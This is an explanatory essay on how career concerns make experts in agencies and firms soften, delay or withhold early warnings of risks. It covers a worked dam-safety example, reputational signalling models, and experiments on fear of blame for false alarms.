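# How career incentives inside expert institutions distort early warnings about emerging risks

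## How a warning travels through an institution and where careers affect it

Central banks, health agencies, science agencies and AI companies employ specialists who often see a danger before the public does. To warn is to tell people who can act that a harm may come, before it is certain. Because it comes early, a warning can be a false alarm, meaning that the harm does not happen. A miss is a harm that nobody warned of before it happened.

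One explanation for missed risks is that the specialists had career concerns, meaning they cared how a statement would affect their later pay, promotion, employment or reputation. An expert who expects to suffer for raising an alarm may soften it, delay it or keep it to herself. This explanation is plausible but fairly hard to prove, because warnings also come late for reasons unrelated to careers, and those reasons produce much of the same evidence.

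Mileti and Peek (2000), writing about nuclear power plant emergencies, divide a warning system into detection, emergency management and public response. Most career pressure falls on emergency management, where staff work out what a sign of danger means and whom to tell. That part therefore needs to be divided further into deciding to raise the matter, drafting the warning, having superiors review it, and releasing it.

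### From an odd reading to a public warning

Ines, an invented analyst, works at a national dam-safety agency. Over a year, seepage has risen by a fifth at three dams of the same design. Faulty gauges could produce that pattern, but so could erosion inside the dams, which can lead to a breach. Ines puts the chance of a breach within two years at 15%.

Whether 15% is enough to justify a warning depends on the stakes. Suppose a needless warning costs the country 1 million euros in inspections and lowered reservoirs, and a breach without a warning costs 49 million more than a breach with one. If *p* is the probability of a breach, warning has the lower expected cost when 49*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 2%. Ines's own threshold may be different. If a false alarm would hurt her career as much as a miss would, her threshold is 50%, so at 15% warning is good for the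 country but bad for her career. If only a miss could hurt her, she would have reason to warn about almost anything. She would then be over-warning, which means warning more often or more strongly than the evidence and the stakes justify.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, make the same point with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between a forecaster's skill at telling dangerous cases from safe ones and the threshold at which she raises the alarm. They argue that blame changes the threshold but not the skill. After critics attack an agency for missing a threat, its staff warn more readily, gain a reputation for false alarms, and then raise the threshold again. Tetlock and Mellers call their curves speculative, and nobody knows how large these swings are in practice.

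Career concerns can discourage people from investigating a risk before there is any finding to suppress. For example, Ines would need two weeks to check the gauges, and her manager is waiting for the annual licensing report. *The Perils of Politicization* (Pillar, 2010) draws on Pillar's 28 years at the CIA to describe analysts who may question welcome hypotheses less closely than unwelcome ones, and who turn to papers that will get a better hearing. This stage is probably the hardest to study because an inquiry that nobody opened leaves no file.

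Suppose she checks, the gauges work, and she now has to decide whether to tell her manager. Withholding or softening her view without being ordered to would be self-censorship. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees, and 34 of them recalled at least one important issue that they had felt unable to raise with a boss. As reasons, 30% mentioned a bad label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% damage to relationships, 25% futility and 22.5% retaliation, meaning a penalty for raising a concern. All 40 came from part-time MBA classes at one university, and their issues were mostly everyday ones like an incompetent colleague or unfair pay, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people keep quiet about a danger to the public. The mixture of motives is more useful, because someone who keeps quiet when speaking up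 seems pointless is not protecting a career. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports an experiment and two surveys in which a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence.

Ines could also wait for another quarter's readings. Delay is the most respectable way to protect oneself because it is often good practice too. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, note that analysts of slow-moving threats usually reach a more accurate and confident judgement by waiting. They also note that some remedies need a long lead time, so a late warning leaves no time for them.

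When Ines does write, she can hedge by wording her assessment more weakly or vaguely than she believes the evidence supports. For example, she might think the probability of erosion is 15% but write that it "cannot be excluded". Sentence order also matters. Pillar observes that "X is true, with these exceptions" and "X is false, with those exceptions" can express the same judgement but leave opposite impressions, so an analyst can placate the reader and still feel that she stood by her view. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, reports from research on wars and mass atrocities that warnings were too often vague or hedged. But whether a statement is hedged depends on what the writer privately believes, so readers cannot identify hedging from the text alone. If Ines had no idea how likely erosion was, "cannot be excluded" would be accurate.

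Dilution is the weakening of a finding as a draft passes up through layers of review, and it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. One reviewer might change "a 15% chance of a breach" to "a material risk of a breach", the next might cut "material", and a third might prefer "seepage warrants continued monitoring". Each edit is defensible, but according to Pillar, edits tend to soften unwelcome findings because managers who fear an angry reaction question those drafts harder, demand more proof and send them back more often, while they let welcome drafts through. Analysts learn this and adjust before anyone asks them to. Pillar bases this on his experience as an insider, not on a count of drafts. Some content is also lost when no careers are at stake. In Moussaïd and colleagues' *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), messages about a risk gradually lost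 content as people passed them along, but the sense of danger grew. Review that reliably makes a text calmer therefore needs some explanation beyond ordinary forgetting.

When a warning is ready for release, the career at stake is usually the director's. Publishing it may anger the ministry that sets the agency's budget, and Pillar says that annoying a policymaker once makes it riskier to do so again. A director may therefore hold back a warning to preserve the agency's influence for a later dispute. There can also be good reasons to hold back, such as the risk of causing panic.

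Finally, the warning reaches someone with the power to act. Meyer describes decision-makers who receive warnings from all sides, usually tied to requests for money, and who look for the interest behind each one. A warning also shifts some responsibility onto its recipients, and the University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* adds that they may see it as a way to deflect blame. Others wait for certainty. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that the idea of an "unambiguous" warning gives policymakers a false sense of security.

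The reaction then affects the next decision to speak. If Ines's 15% is exactly right, about 85 out of 100 such warnings will be false alarms. A fair superior would judge her by what she knew at the time, but one with outcome bias would judge her by how things turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988) studied this bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* by asking students to rate medical and gambling decisions whose results they were shown. Their first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023) found the effect again with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Ines would be right to warn, but a boss with this bias would usually think her foolish afterwards.

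### Other reasons for a late warning

Suppose one of the dams fails after the agency published no warning, or only a weak one. Career concerns are one possible explanation, but there are at least five others.

- Honest uncertainty. The staff looked at ambiguous readings and thought a breach unlikely. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argues that no reorganisation can remove this kind of error, because the evidence itself is ambiguous. Ikani and colleagues add that the task gets harder when an event breaks with past patterns or moves fast.
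- A wrong model shared by the whole profession. Every engineer learned at university that this type of clay core seals its own leaks, so nobody had an alarming view to suppress.
- Poor information flow. Ines had the seepage data, another office had the ground surveys, and neither set looked worrying alone.
- Political orders. The minister forbade publication until after an election.
- A clear warning that the recipients ignored.

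Some other causes of failed warnings overlap with career concerns. A shared model may survive because doubters shift their stated views towards those of colleagues or superiors, which outsiders can't easily distinguish from real agreement. Orders from superiors can also be hard to separate from career concerns. Pillar thinks direct pressure on analysts is uncommon and often fails, and that most of the influence comes from analysts knowing what their superiors want to hear. Distinguishing career concerns from other causes still matters for remedies, because legal protection for dissenters does not correct a wrong textbook.

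Betts and Meyer disagree about the last item on the list. Betts attributes major failures primarily to leaders' psychology and much less to analysts' failure to detect the relevant data. Meyer thinks the literature overestimates how many warnings people gave and underestimates how hard it is to give a persuasive one. Reading what the leaders received can settle the question in a particular case.

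### Four tests

To separate career concerns from the other explanations, an investigator can put four questions to any case.

1. The belief test: did staff hold the alarming view beforehand?
2. The gap test: was the official text weaker than the private view?
3. The cost test: is there evidence that a career cost caused the gap?
4. The comparison test: did equally informed people without that career stake warn earlier?

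If the belief test fails, honest uncertainty, a wrong model or scattered information is the better explanation. Private alarm often appears in more than one person's email. In Milliken and colleagues' interviews, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet about a problem indicated that co-workers also knew of it and kept quiet. If the belief test succeeds and the gap test fails, the institution passed on what its staff thought, and the fault probably lies with whoever received it.

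Most cases are likely to be hard to settle on the cost test. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, quote the atmospheric scientist Jonathan Shanklin as suggesting that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". This is one man's recollection, and even if it is accurate, it doesn't show why the report was milder. Brysse and colleagues note that scientists feared public attack for crying wolf, but also that scientific norms of restraint lead researchers to demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for dull ones. Both would make the report more cautious. Pillar describes the same problem in intelligence work, where people can rarely prove distortion because they can't show what the analysts would have written in a different political climate. Better evidence would be a threat, a demotion, a note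 written at the time in which someone gives fear as the reason, or an experiment that varies the penalty while keeping the facts the same.

The comparison test partly supplies the missing alternative. A retired engineer with the same gauge readings and no promotion to lose is roughly like Ines without her career concern. The comparison is imperfect because outsiders seldom have quite the same information, and some gain attention by sounding alarmed.

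Ikani and colleagues use a related framework. They start with who was surprised, then assess whether the warnings were accurate, timely and convincing, and then whether decision-makers paid attention, kept an open mind and accepted the analysis. The framework is meant to judge performance, so it has no direct counterpart to the cost test.

### Why hindsight makes the tests hard to apply

Most investigations begin after the harm, when everyone knows which sign mattered. Fischhoff (2025), in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, describes how people don't realise how much seeing an event has changed their view of it, so it seems more likely than it did in foresight. Bernstein et al. (2016) recount a study in which participants estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and afterwards remembered their estimates as closer to what had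 happened. However, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three replications of Fischhoff's separate 1975 experiment, one successful and two failed. That experiment used historical vignettes, so the failures count less against the finding about people's memory of their own forecasts.

Interviews are therefore weak evidence for the belief test. Ikani and colleagues expect analysts to unintentionally understate how surprised they were, because surprise implies professional failure. They expect decision-makers to overstate their surprise, because it excuses inaction. *The Three Tensions of Investigating Intelligence Failures* adds that inquiries differ in how soon they begin and in whether they seek blame or lessons. An official who faces blame has an obvious reason to remember being privately alarmed and afraid of their boss.

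A worse problem is the selection of cases. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, takes from Betts the proposition that accurate signals are always in the pipeline before a significant failure. If so, finding one afterwards proves very little. Imagine 100 analysts like Ines, each with a separate warning that has a 15% chance of being right and that a manager buries. About 15 harms follow. Investigators examine only those 15 cases and find a buried, correct warning in each. Anyone who reads only their findings will conclude that buried warnings are always right, although about 85 of the 100 were followed by no harm. Successful warnings can also be miscounted, because if a warning gets a dam repaired, the dam doesn't fail and the warning looks like a false alarm.

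The same selection affects the remaining tests. An investigator who searches thousands of messages for the most alarming one and compares it with the official text will nearly always find a gap. Penalties draw scrutiny when the person penalized turned out to be right. With enough outsiders, someone will have warned early about almost anything. Documents dated before the event are the best protection against this selection, especially when an institution files its forecasts and objections regardless of what happens later.

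## What economic models predict about experts who protect their reputations

The 2% threshold at Ines's dams is an example of a general rule. If a precaution costs *C* and averts a loss *L*, a warning benefits society whenever the probability of disaster, *p*, is above *C*/*L*.

An expert who cares only about her career weighs the blame she would suffer for a false alarm (*F*), the blame for a miss (*M*), and the credit for a correct warning (*G*). If the risk is real with probability *p*, she expects *pG* − (1 − *p*)*F* from warning and −*pM* from keeping quiet. Warning is therefore better for her when *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *G* + *M*).

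With *C* = 1, *L* = 100, *F* = 4, *G* = 1 and *M* = 1, society's threshold is 1% and the expert's is 4/6, or about 67%. At any probability between the two, she stays silent even though society would be better off with a warning.

When *M* is small even though a miss does great harm to everyone else, the usual reason is that the other experts missed the danger too. If nine analysts out of ten reported a danger, their boss will think badly of the one who didn't, but if all ten missed it, the boss is more likely to conclude that nobody could have seen it coming. A false alarm can usually be traced to one person, so *F* stays large even when *M* is close to zero.

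A large enough *M* reverses the bias. The two thresholds match when (*G* + *M*)/*F* equals (*L* − *C*)/*C*, which is 99 in this example, so *M* would have to be 395. If *M* is 795, the expert's threshold falls to 0.5% and she warns about dangers that don't justify the precaution. Whether career concerns predict silence therefore depends on how the ratio of blame for misses to blame for false alarms compares with the ratio of the real costs.

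### A worked example

So far *F*, *G* and *M* have been arbitrary numbers, but models of career concerns derive them from what employers learn about an expert's ability. The approach goes back to Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), in which managers care how the labour market judges their ability from their performance. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) also credits Holmström with the first model in which abler managers have more precise information. This is the relevant version for warnings, because an expert's ability is mostly how accurate her information is.

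In a simple model, a disaster has a prior probability of 10%. Half of experts are good and get a signal that is always right, while the other half are bad and get a signal no better than a coin toss. An expert doesn't know which kind she is. She sees her signal, reports either alarm or calm, and wants her employer to think she is good. The employer later sees whether the disaster happened.

Across both kinds of expert, signals are right 75% of the time. The probability of an alarming signal and a disaster is 10% × 75% = 7.5%. The probability of an alarming signal and no disaster is 90% × 25% = 22.5%. Alarming signals therefore occur 30% of the time, and disaster follows 25% of them (7.5/30).

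Now suppose the employer expects honest reports. A wrong report proves that the expert is bad, because good experts are never wrong. A correct report raises the probability that she is good from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 0.67, since good experts are always right and bad ones are right half the time. An expert who has just seen an alarming signal faces these prospects:

| Report | Reputation if disaster comes (25%) | Reputation if it doesn't (75%) | Expected reputation |
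|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.67 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Calm | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

So she reports calm. Because she would also report calm after a calm signal, a sensible employer learns nothing from her report and leaves her reputation at 0.5.

The expert in this example doesn't warn because she wants to be right, and a disaster with a 25% chance probably won't happen. False alarms and misses are punished equally, since either takes her reputation to zero. The result also doesn't depend on outcome bias. Only bad experts raise false alarms in this example, so an employer who thinks less of an expert after one is reasoning correctly, and training employers to ignore hindsight would not fix the problem.

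The importance of the lost information depends on the stakes. Disaster is still 3.6% likely after a calm signal, so if the precaution is worth taking at any risk above 1%, society should take it whatever the expert reports. But suppose the precaution costs 1 and averts a loss of 5, which raises the threshold to 20%. Without useful reports, nobody takes the precaution and the expected loss is 0.5. With honest reports, society takes the precaution 30% of the time and suffers a disaster without warning 2.5% of the time, for an expected cost of 0.3 + 0.125 = 0.425, which is 15% lower.

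Honest reporting becomes possible again when an alarming signal makes disaster at least as likely as not. If the prior is *q*, this requires 0.75*q* ≥ 0.25(1 − *q*), so *q* has to be at least 25%. Ottaviani and Sørensen's general condition is that the prior must lie between (1 − *t*)/2 and (1 + *t*)/2, where *t* is average ability on a scale from 0 (coin toss) to 1 (always right). Here *t* is one half, so the range is 25% to 75%. Above 75%, the same wish to look competent leads experts with reassuring signals to report alarm. Emerging risks usually look unlikely when first noticed, so the model mostly predicts that experts will keep quiet about them. Honesty isn't guaranteed even within the range, because there is always another equilibrium in which employers ignore reports and experts have no reason to make them informative.

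### Why full honesty usually fails

If an expert's evidence can take only two values, she can either report the truth or its opposite, and the opposite is often too big a lie to help her reputation. Real evidence varies by degree, so she can distort it slightly. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when signals are continuous, experts won't be fully honest under almost every combination of prior beliefs and attitudes to reputation. An expert whose employer takes her at her word will report the reading that would make her look best on average, which is rarely the exact reading she has. In their main examples, the reading she reports is closer to what everyone already expected, because an extreme report looks like it came from a bad signal.

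An employer who knows this will correct for it, and the expert will expect the correction, so only coarse information gets through. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen 1999), which presents an earlier version of the theory, found that the most informative equilibrium has at most two messages, which convey the direction of the expert's information but not its intensity. For example, Ines could credibly report that the danger is higher than people think, but not whether it is 15% or 40%. Warnings could therefore be vague even when no timid reviewer has softened them.

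The prediction changes if experts know how good they are. In the worked example, a good expert would know that her alarming signal was right and could safely report it. But Ottaviani and Sørensen also find that experts are tempted to exaggerate when employers expect them to report their overall beliefs, because better-informed people hold more extreme beliefs. They add that a winner-take-all contest may push experts to differ from each other. Career incentives may therefore also lead a confident expert, or one trying to look confident, to overstate a risk.

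### Following colleagues and bosses

Experts usually know what others have already said. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputations can rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In the model, two managers decide one after the other, and neither knows whether she is smart or dumb. Smart managers tend to receive the same signal, so a disagreement suggests that at least one of them is dumb. A shared mistake does less damage to their reputations, because a misleading signal could have fooled two smart managers.

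Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding needed this correlation between smart people's signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it generally doesn't. If the prior in the worked example is raised to 40%, honesty is possible. Two experts then report in turn. Ana sees a calm signal and reports it, which lowers everyone's estimate to 18%. Ben then sees an alarming signal, which cancels out Ana's and returns his private estimate to 40%. Because that is still below half, he does better by reporting calm. Anyone who comes after him is in the same position, so ten calm reports would contain no more information than Ana's alone. Correlation between signals matters only in special cases, such as a prior of exactly 50%, where Ana's report would lower the estimate to 25% and an alarming signal would leave Ben indifferent.

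People also herd without any career concerns. If Ben were deciding for himself about a precaution worth taking only above a 50% probability, he would follow Ana because her evidence counted against his. If the threshold were 20%, he would disagree with her. An outside observer who sees Ben agree with Ana can't tell his motive without knowing the stakes and his private belief.

An employee can conform to a boss's views instead of a colleague's. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models an employee who must find something out for a boss who has some information of his own. According to Prat's summary in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the employee also has a hint of what the boss knows and shifts her report towards it. This isn't a career-concern model, because the boss can pay according to the report. He could make her honest by paying the same whatever she reports, but then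 she would put in as little effort as possible. This is a dilemma for early warnings, because somebody has to put in the effort to notice an odd reading before anyone can report it honestly.

### Looking like an alarmist

In the models so far, employers are unsure of an expert's ability. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser whose motives are uncertain. A "good" adviser wants what the decision-maker wants, while a "bad" one always pushes for one particular decision. In Morris's example, a social scientist who isn't racist concludes that affirmative action is a bad policy, but recommends it anyway because opposing it would make her look racist.

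For warnings, the bad adviser could be someone who always calls for more precautions, perhaps because her office's budget depends on them. In any equilibrium where advice is informative, she raises the alarm more often than a good adviser. Every alarm therefore lowers the reputation of whoever raises it, and whether it turns out to be right affects only by how much.

Reputation matters even to an adviser with no interest in pay or promotion, because she wants people to listen to her next warning. Suppose her information is right 90% of the time and the decision-maker initially puts the chance of danger at 50%. In the last period of Morris's model, when she no longer needs to protect her reputation, an alarm raises his estimate to 83% if he is 90% sure that she is unbiased, but only to 63% if he is 50% sure. So in earlier periods she may hold back a true warning to keep her later ones persuasive.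 If she cares enough about the future, her advice conveys no information. Pillar described intelligence managers making a similar calculation about their influence with policymakers.

In Morris's model, concern for reputation also makes biased advisers tone down their advice and helps the decision-maker identify them, and either benefit can outweigh the lost honesty. The direction of the distortion depends on which bias people suspect. If they think advisers play down risks because an industry pays them, honest advisers will avoid reassurance and over-warn to protect their reputations.

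### What the boss gets to see

More transparency would not solve all of these problems, because its effect depends on what the boss observes. In Prat's model, observing the consequences of an expert's decision helps, but observing the decision itself can make the expert conform.

His example has equal numbers of good and bad experts and two equally likely states. To apply it to warnings, suppose good experts always recognise a harmless reading, but do no better than a coin toss when the danger is real. Bad experts guess in both cases. The expert decides whether to order a precaution, which is right only when the danger is real.

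Suppose the boss sees the expert's decision, learns whether the reading was harmless or dangerous, and expects her to follow her signal honestly. If the reading was harmless, the chance that she is a good expert is two-thirds if she treated it as harmless and zero if she treated it as dangerous. If the reading was dangerous, the chance is one-half whatever she decided. Treating every reading as harmless is therefore never worse for her reputation and sometimes better, so every expert does it and half their decisions are wrong. If the boss sees only whether things turned out well, the expert does best by following her signal, and she is right 5/8 of the time. If good experts instead excelled at recognising real danger, they would all order precautions when the boss could see their decisions, and so would the other experts.

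Letting the boss see experts' decisions does damage only when one signal reflects much better on their ability than the other. Otherwise experts follow their signals anyway, and seeing their decisions helps the boss learn who is good. Prat also shows that conformity becomes more tempting when the boss is less likely to see the consequences, because the fear of being visibly wrong restrains it. Early warnings are vulnerable to this because their outcomes may take years to appear, or never appear if the precaution works. These findings suggest keeping internal advice confidential until people can judge the result. Prat reports that more than thirty countries with open-government codes allow some short-term secrecy while a decision is under way. A public warning can't stay secret, so the argument applies to drafts, minutes and votes. Central banks that publish such records are a natural place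 to test it.

### Experts with more to lose

*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) shows that eminent experts can be more cautious than others, even though they have reputation to spare. In the model, an expert recommends a safe or a risky option. Only the risky option, if her boss adopts it, visibly succeeds or fails. A safe recommendation leaves her reputation unchanged, so the earlier threshold applies with *M* = 0. She recommends the risky option when its chance of success is above *F*/(*F* + *G*), where *F* is now the reputation she loses if it fails and *G* is the reputation she gains if it succeeds.

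Whether experts become more cautious as their reputation grows depends on how *F* and *G* change with reputation. Suppose *G* is 0.2 for everyone and *F* is 0.1 plus half the expert's current reputation. An expert with a reputation of 0.2 needs a 50% chance of success, while one with a reputation of 0.8 needs 71%. In general, caution increases with reputation if the growth in *F*, weighted by the chance of failure at the threshold, is at least as large as the growth in *G*, weighted by the chance of success at the threshold.

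In Lukyanov and Vlasova's counterexample, the gain from success, *G*, grows with reputation instead. If *F* is 0.3 for everyone and *G* is 0.1 plus half of current reputation, the threshold is 60% for the junior expert and 38% for the eminent one, so a higher reputation makes an expert bolder.

The condition is best treated as an assumption, because Lukyanov and Vlasova's attempt to derive it from a model with normally distributed signals contains a sign error. In their derivation, experts with higher reputations before a failure have lower reputations after it, whereas Bayes' rule implies that they would still have higher ones. Lukyanov and Vlasova also suggest that eminent experts are cautious partly because bosses adopt their advice more often, but the probability of adoption cancels out of the threshold.

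It is also unclear whether warning is the risky option or the safe one. If raising an alarm tests an expert's judgment and silence doesn't, warning is the risky option and senior people would warn less. But an engineer who has to approve a launch takes the safe option by refusing, so more caution would mean more warnings. The assumption that *M* = 0 fits disasters poorly, because people notice them whether or not anyone warned.

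Experts may also have reason to withhold advice when failure carries no special blame. *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2026) models an expert who can earn a steady income from routine work while withholding advice that would test her ability. A test would leave her expected reputation unchanged, but she may avoid it if she dislikes risk to her income. In one of the paper's examples, even a success can lead an expert to stop giving advice. The model is about project approvals, so it applies to warnings only by analogy.

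### Assumptions and tests

Most of these models assume that experts care only about reputation. Morris's good adviser also cares about the public, but even that doesn't guarantee her honesty. None of the models includes a professional duty to report or a conscience that makes lying unpleasant in itself, and adding either would make honesty easier. We also can't learn from the models how large *F* and *M* are in a real agency, and most of them predict either too little alarm or too much depending on numbers that an outsider would have to guess.

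The models also assume that listeners are rational and know how experts behave. An employer who knows that everyone reports calm gives those reports no weight. Ottaviani and Sørensen are explicit that a rational listener isn't fooled on average, so the models predict less precise advice in equilibrium, not that listeners will systematically underestimate danger. If real ministers take calm reports at face value, they will underestimate the danger, but because of their own credulity as well as the experts' career incentives.

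This makes the theory hard to test. A forecast can be unbiased and still leave out much of what the forecaster knew. Ottaviani and Sørensen propose checking whether an expert's private information predicts the outcome better than her report alone does. Researchers rarely have that private information, so they usually check instead whether forecast errors are related to the forecasts. An agency could do better by having analysts record a probability before they see anyone else's or start drafting.

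## Experiments on fear of blame for false alarms

Outsiders rarely know what an expert privately believes, but an experimenter can tell participants what to believe and then vary the negative consequences they would face for giving a warning. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) did this in ten studies with 5,342 participants, reported in *Crying Wolf*.

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being biological risk experts who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous new virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions if it emerged. If it never emerged, the money would be wasted. The warning is easy to justify, because even if the virus would kill only two million people, the vaccine would save 100,000 lives on average, at $100,000 each.

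The researchers told half the participants that everyone would know who had given the warning, and told the other half that they would stay anonymous. They assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, anonymity lowered average worry about blame by 1.22 points, from 4.12 to 2.90, but raised average willingness to warn by only 0.69, from 4.56 to 5.25. Willingness averaged above the midpoint of 4 even among participants who would be identified, so fear of blame made people less willing to warn but did not turn the typical participant against it.

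If people fear blame for false alarms, they should mind warning about unlikely risks more than about likely ones. To test this, the team asked 539 Americans to imagine a storm. Some were told it was 1% likely but would kill 100 million people, and the rest that it was 99% likely and would kill one million, so expected deaths were nearly the same. Participants imagined that they were going to warn publicly, and rated how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to do it anonymously instead. Willingness to pay averaged 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely one, and fear of blame averaged 4.39 and 3.65, respectively. But the storms differed in deadliness as well as likelihood, and some people might not want their name on a warning that could cause mass panic, whether or not it came true.

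For both storms, the 381 Chinese participants who answered the same questions were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity. Caviola and colleagues suggest that collectivism may make people care more about what others think. Fear of official punishment could also explain the difference.

Two further samples came closer to real decision-makers. In one, 498 elected local policymakers in the US imagined that only they knew of a threat to their municipality's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. They rated on a five-point scale whether they would rather sign a newspaper article alerting the public or leave it unsigned. Those with the unlikely loss favoured anonymity more, averaging 3.87 against 4.14 for those with the likely loss. Higher scores must therefore mean a stronger preference for signing, so both groups leaned towards using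 their own names.

In the other sample, 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences imagined warning society and the government about risks from advanced AI. Their worry about criticism averaged 3.56 for an unlikely but severe risk and 2.96 for a likely but moderate one, although the two risks were equally important to prepare for. These figures measure worry, which the first study suggests changes more easily than willingness to warn.

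Most of the blame in these scenarios comes from the public, but an analyst like Ines depends more on a superior, who controls her pay and promotion and can read her reasoning. The blame questions also covered only warning, so they help assess the consequences of a false alarm but not those of failing to warn of a real danger. Someone who dreads looking like an alarmist may still warn because she dreads a preventable disaster more.

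### Do people really blame those who raise false alarms?

Caviola and colleagues found that people consider a decision to warn less justified if the harm then doesn't happen. Judges and lawyers, whose work requires them to assess past conduct fairly, showed the same pattern.

Baron and Hershey point out that when a decision-maker has information the judge lacks, a bad result can be fair evidence against her decision, because it suggests that her information was poor or that she misread it. Marking her down for the result is outcome bias when the judge knows everything she knew.

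In one experiment, participants judged decisions after being told both the odds and the outcome. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition, and a bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Participants rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Across seven such pairs, the average gap was 0.70. Each participant saw both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the gap smaller.

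The only replication of Baron and Hershey in FORRT's atlas, by Aiyer and colleagues, used the same heart case but showed each participant only one outcome. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. These effects are large, but they come from a single medical story. Participants rated the decision lower when the operation failed, but on average they still rated it positively.

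The participants Baron and Hershey asked in the original experiments said that outcomes shouldn't count, but they still let outcomes affect their judgments. In the replication, only 44 people said outcomes shouldn't count, and most thought they should. If superiors agree with the majority, reminding them about outcome bias may not help much, because they won't see anything to correct.

Neither study included people who rated the decision without learning its outcome. Aiyer and colleagues note that the effects of good and bad news therefore can't be separated. For warnings, the difference in ratings could mean that people punish false alarms, or that they give extra credit to warnings that come true. Only the first would make a false alarm worse for a career than a decision whose outcome is unknown.

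A rational boss would hold a false alarm against Ines only slightly. Suppose her boss thinks there is a 50% chance that she is well calibrated, so that the risk is 15% when she says 15%, and a 50% chance that she is an alarmist and the risk is 1%. If nothing happens, the chance that she is well calibrated falls to 46%, because nothing would usually happen in either case. If a dam fails, it rises to 94%. A boss who hears only "danger" and not the probability may treat the warning as a failed prediction when nothing happens.

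This may be why it helps to state a probability. In another of the *Crying Wolf* studies, people trusted a warner more and blamed her less after a false alarm if she had said how likely the risk was. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn likewise found that people are more likely to trust and follow weather warnings that include a probability estimate. Ines is therefore safer writing "a 15% chance of a breach" than giving a bare alarm, and readers still learn what she thinks, which they would not from "cannot be excluded".

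Participants were also more willing to warn when objective evidence supported the risk. Caviola and colleagues give the example of an asteroid that anyone can see approaching. Even if it misses, nobody can say the astronomer imagined the threat. Early warnings rarely have this protection because they tend to rest on models and judgement calls that others can dispute afterwards.

People may also anticipate outcome bias before anyone has blamed them. *Prospective Outcome Bias* (Lewis and Simmons, 2020) found that people work harder to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 15% is worth as much as raising it from 85% to 95%, but someone who pays for the first improvement will probably still fail and feel that they wasted the money. Lewis and Simmons suggest that people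 foresee this judgement and avoid the expense. A warning about a 5% risk has the same drawback, because it will probably seem wasted even if it was right to give it.

### The first person to warn

People were much more likely to warn about an unlikely, large-scale risk if others had already done so. Caviola and colleagues attribute this to shared blame, since someone who joins a group of warners won't be the only one who looks foolish if the warning proves false. Shared blame also protects experts when they all miss the same danger. It may not be the whole explanation, because people may also take earlier warnings as a sign that the evidence is stronger or that somebody is listening.

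The team then used a simulation to show how one warning could lead to many. Experts who think a risk is very likely, or who care less about their reputations, warn first and make it safer for the next most willing experts to warn too.

Whether a group of experts issues a warning can depend heavily on one person. Ten experts might all think a risk deserves a warning but differ in how many colleagues must speak before they will. One would speak alone, another after one colleague had, a third after two, and so on. Once the first expert speaks, the other nine eventually follow. If she leaves and her replacement needs one colleague to go first, nobody speaks, even though the other nine haven't changed their minds.

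The simulation's results depend on its assumptions, which may not hold in real agencies. It also implies that the number of signatures on a public letter is hard to interpret. The person who starts the cascade may be the one who overestimates the risk most, and ten signatures could come from ten privately worried experts or from a few worried ones whom the rest followed.

### When money is at stake

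Participants in *Crying Wolf* risked nothing by saying that they would warn. Research on whistleblowing suggests that people overstate their willingness to act in such cases. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) compared studies of whether people report wrongdoing in their organisation. More than 60% said they would do so in imagined scenarios, but fewer than 40% did in staged situations and games with money. The comparison included only two studies of each kind, and the studies also differed in other ways. If the same holds for warnings, people are less willing to warn than the *Crying Wolf* averages suggest, but that wouldn't tell us whether anonymity makes a bigger or smaller difference in real life.

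*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) tested the reputational models' prediction that experts will hide signals of unlikely events, using 94 paid participants. A "reporter" saw the outer colour of a ball, either blue or orange, but not the colour of its core. Half the time the outer colour was guaranteed to match the core, and half the time it was unrelated to the core. The reporter announced a colour. An "evaluator" then saw the core and estimated the chance that the reporter had been well informed, and the reporter earned more when that estimate was higher.

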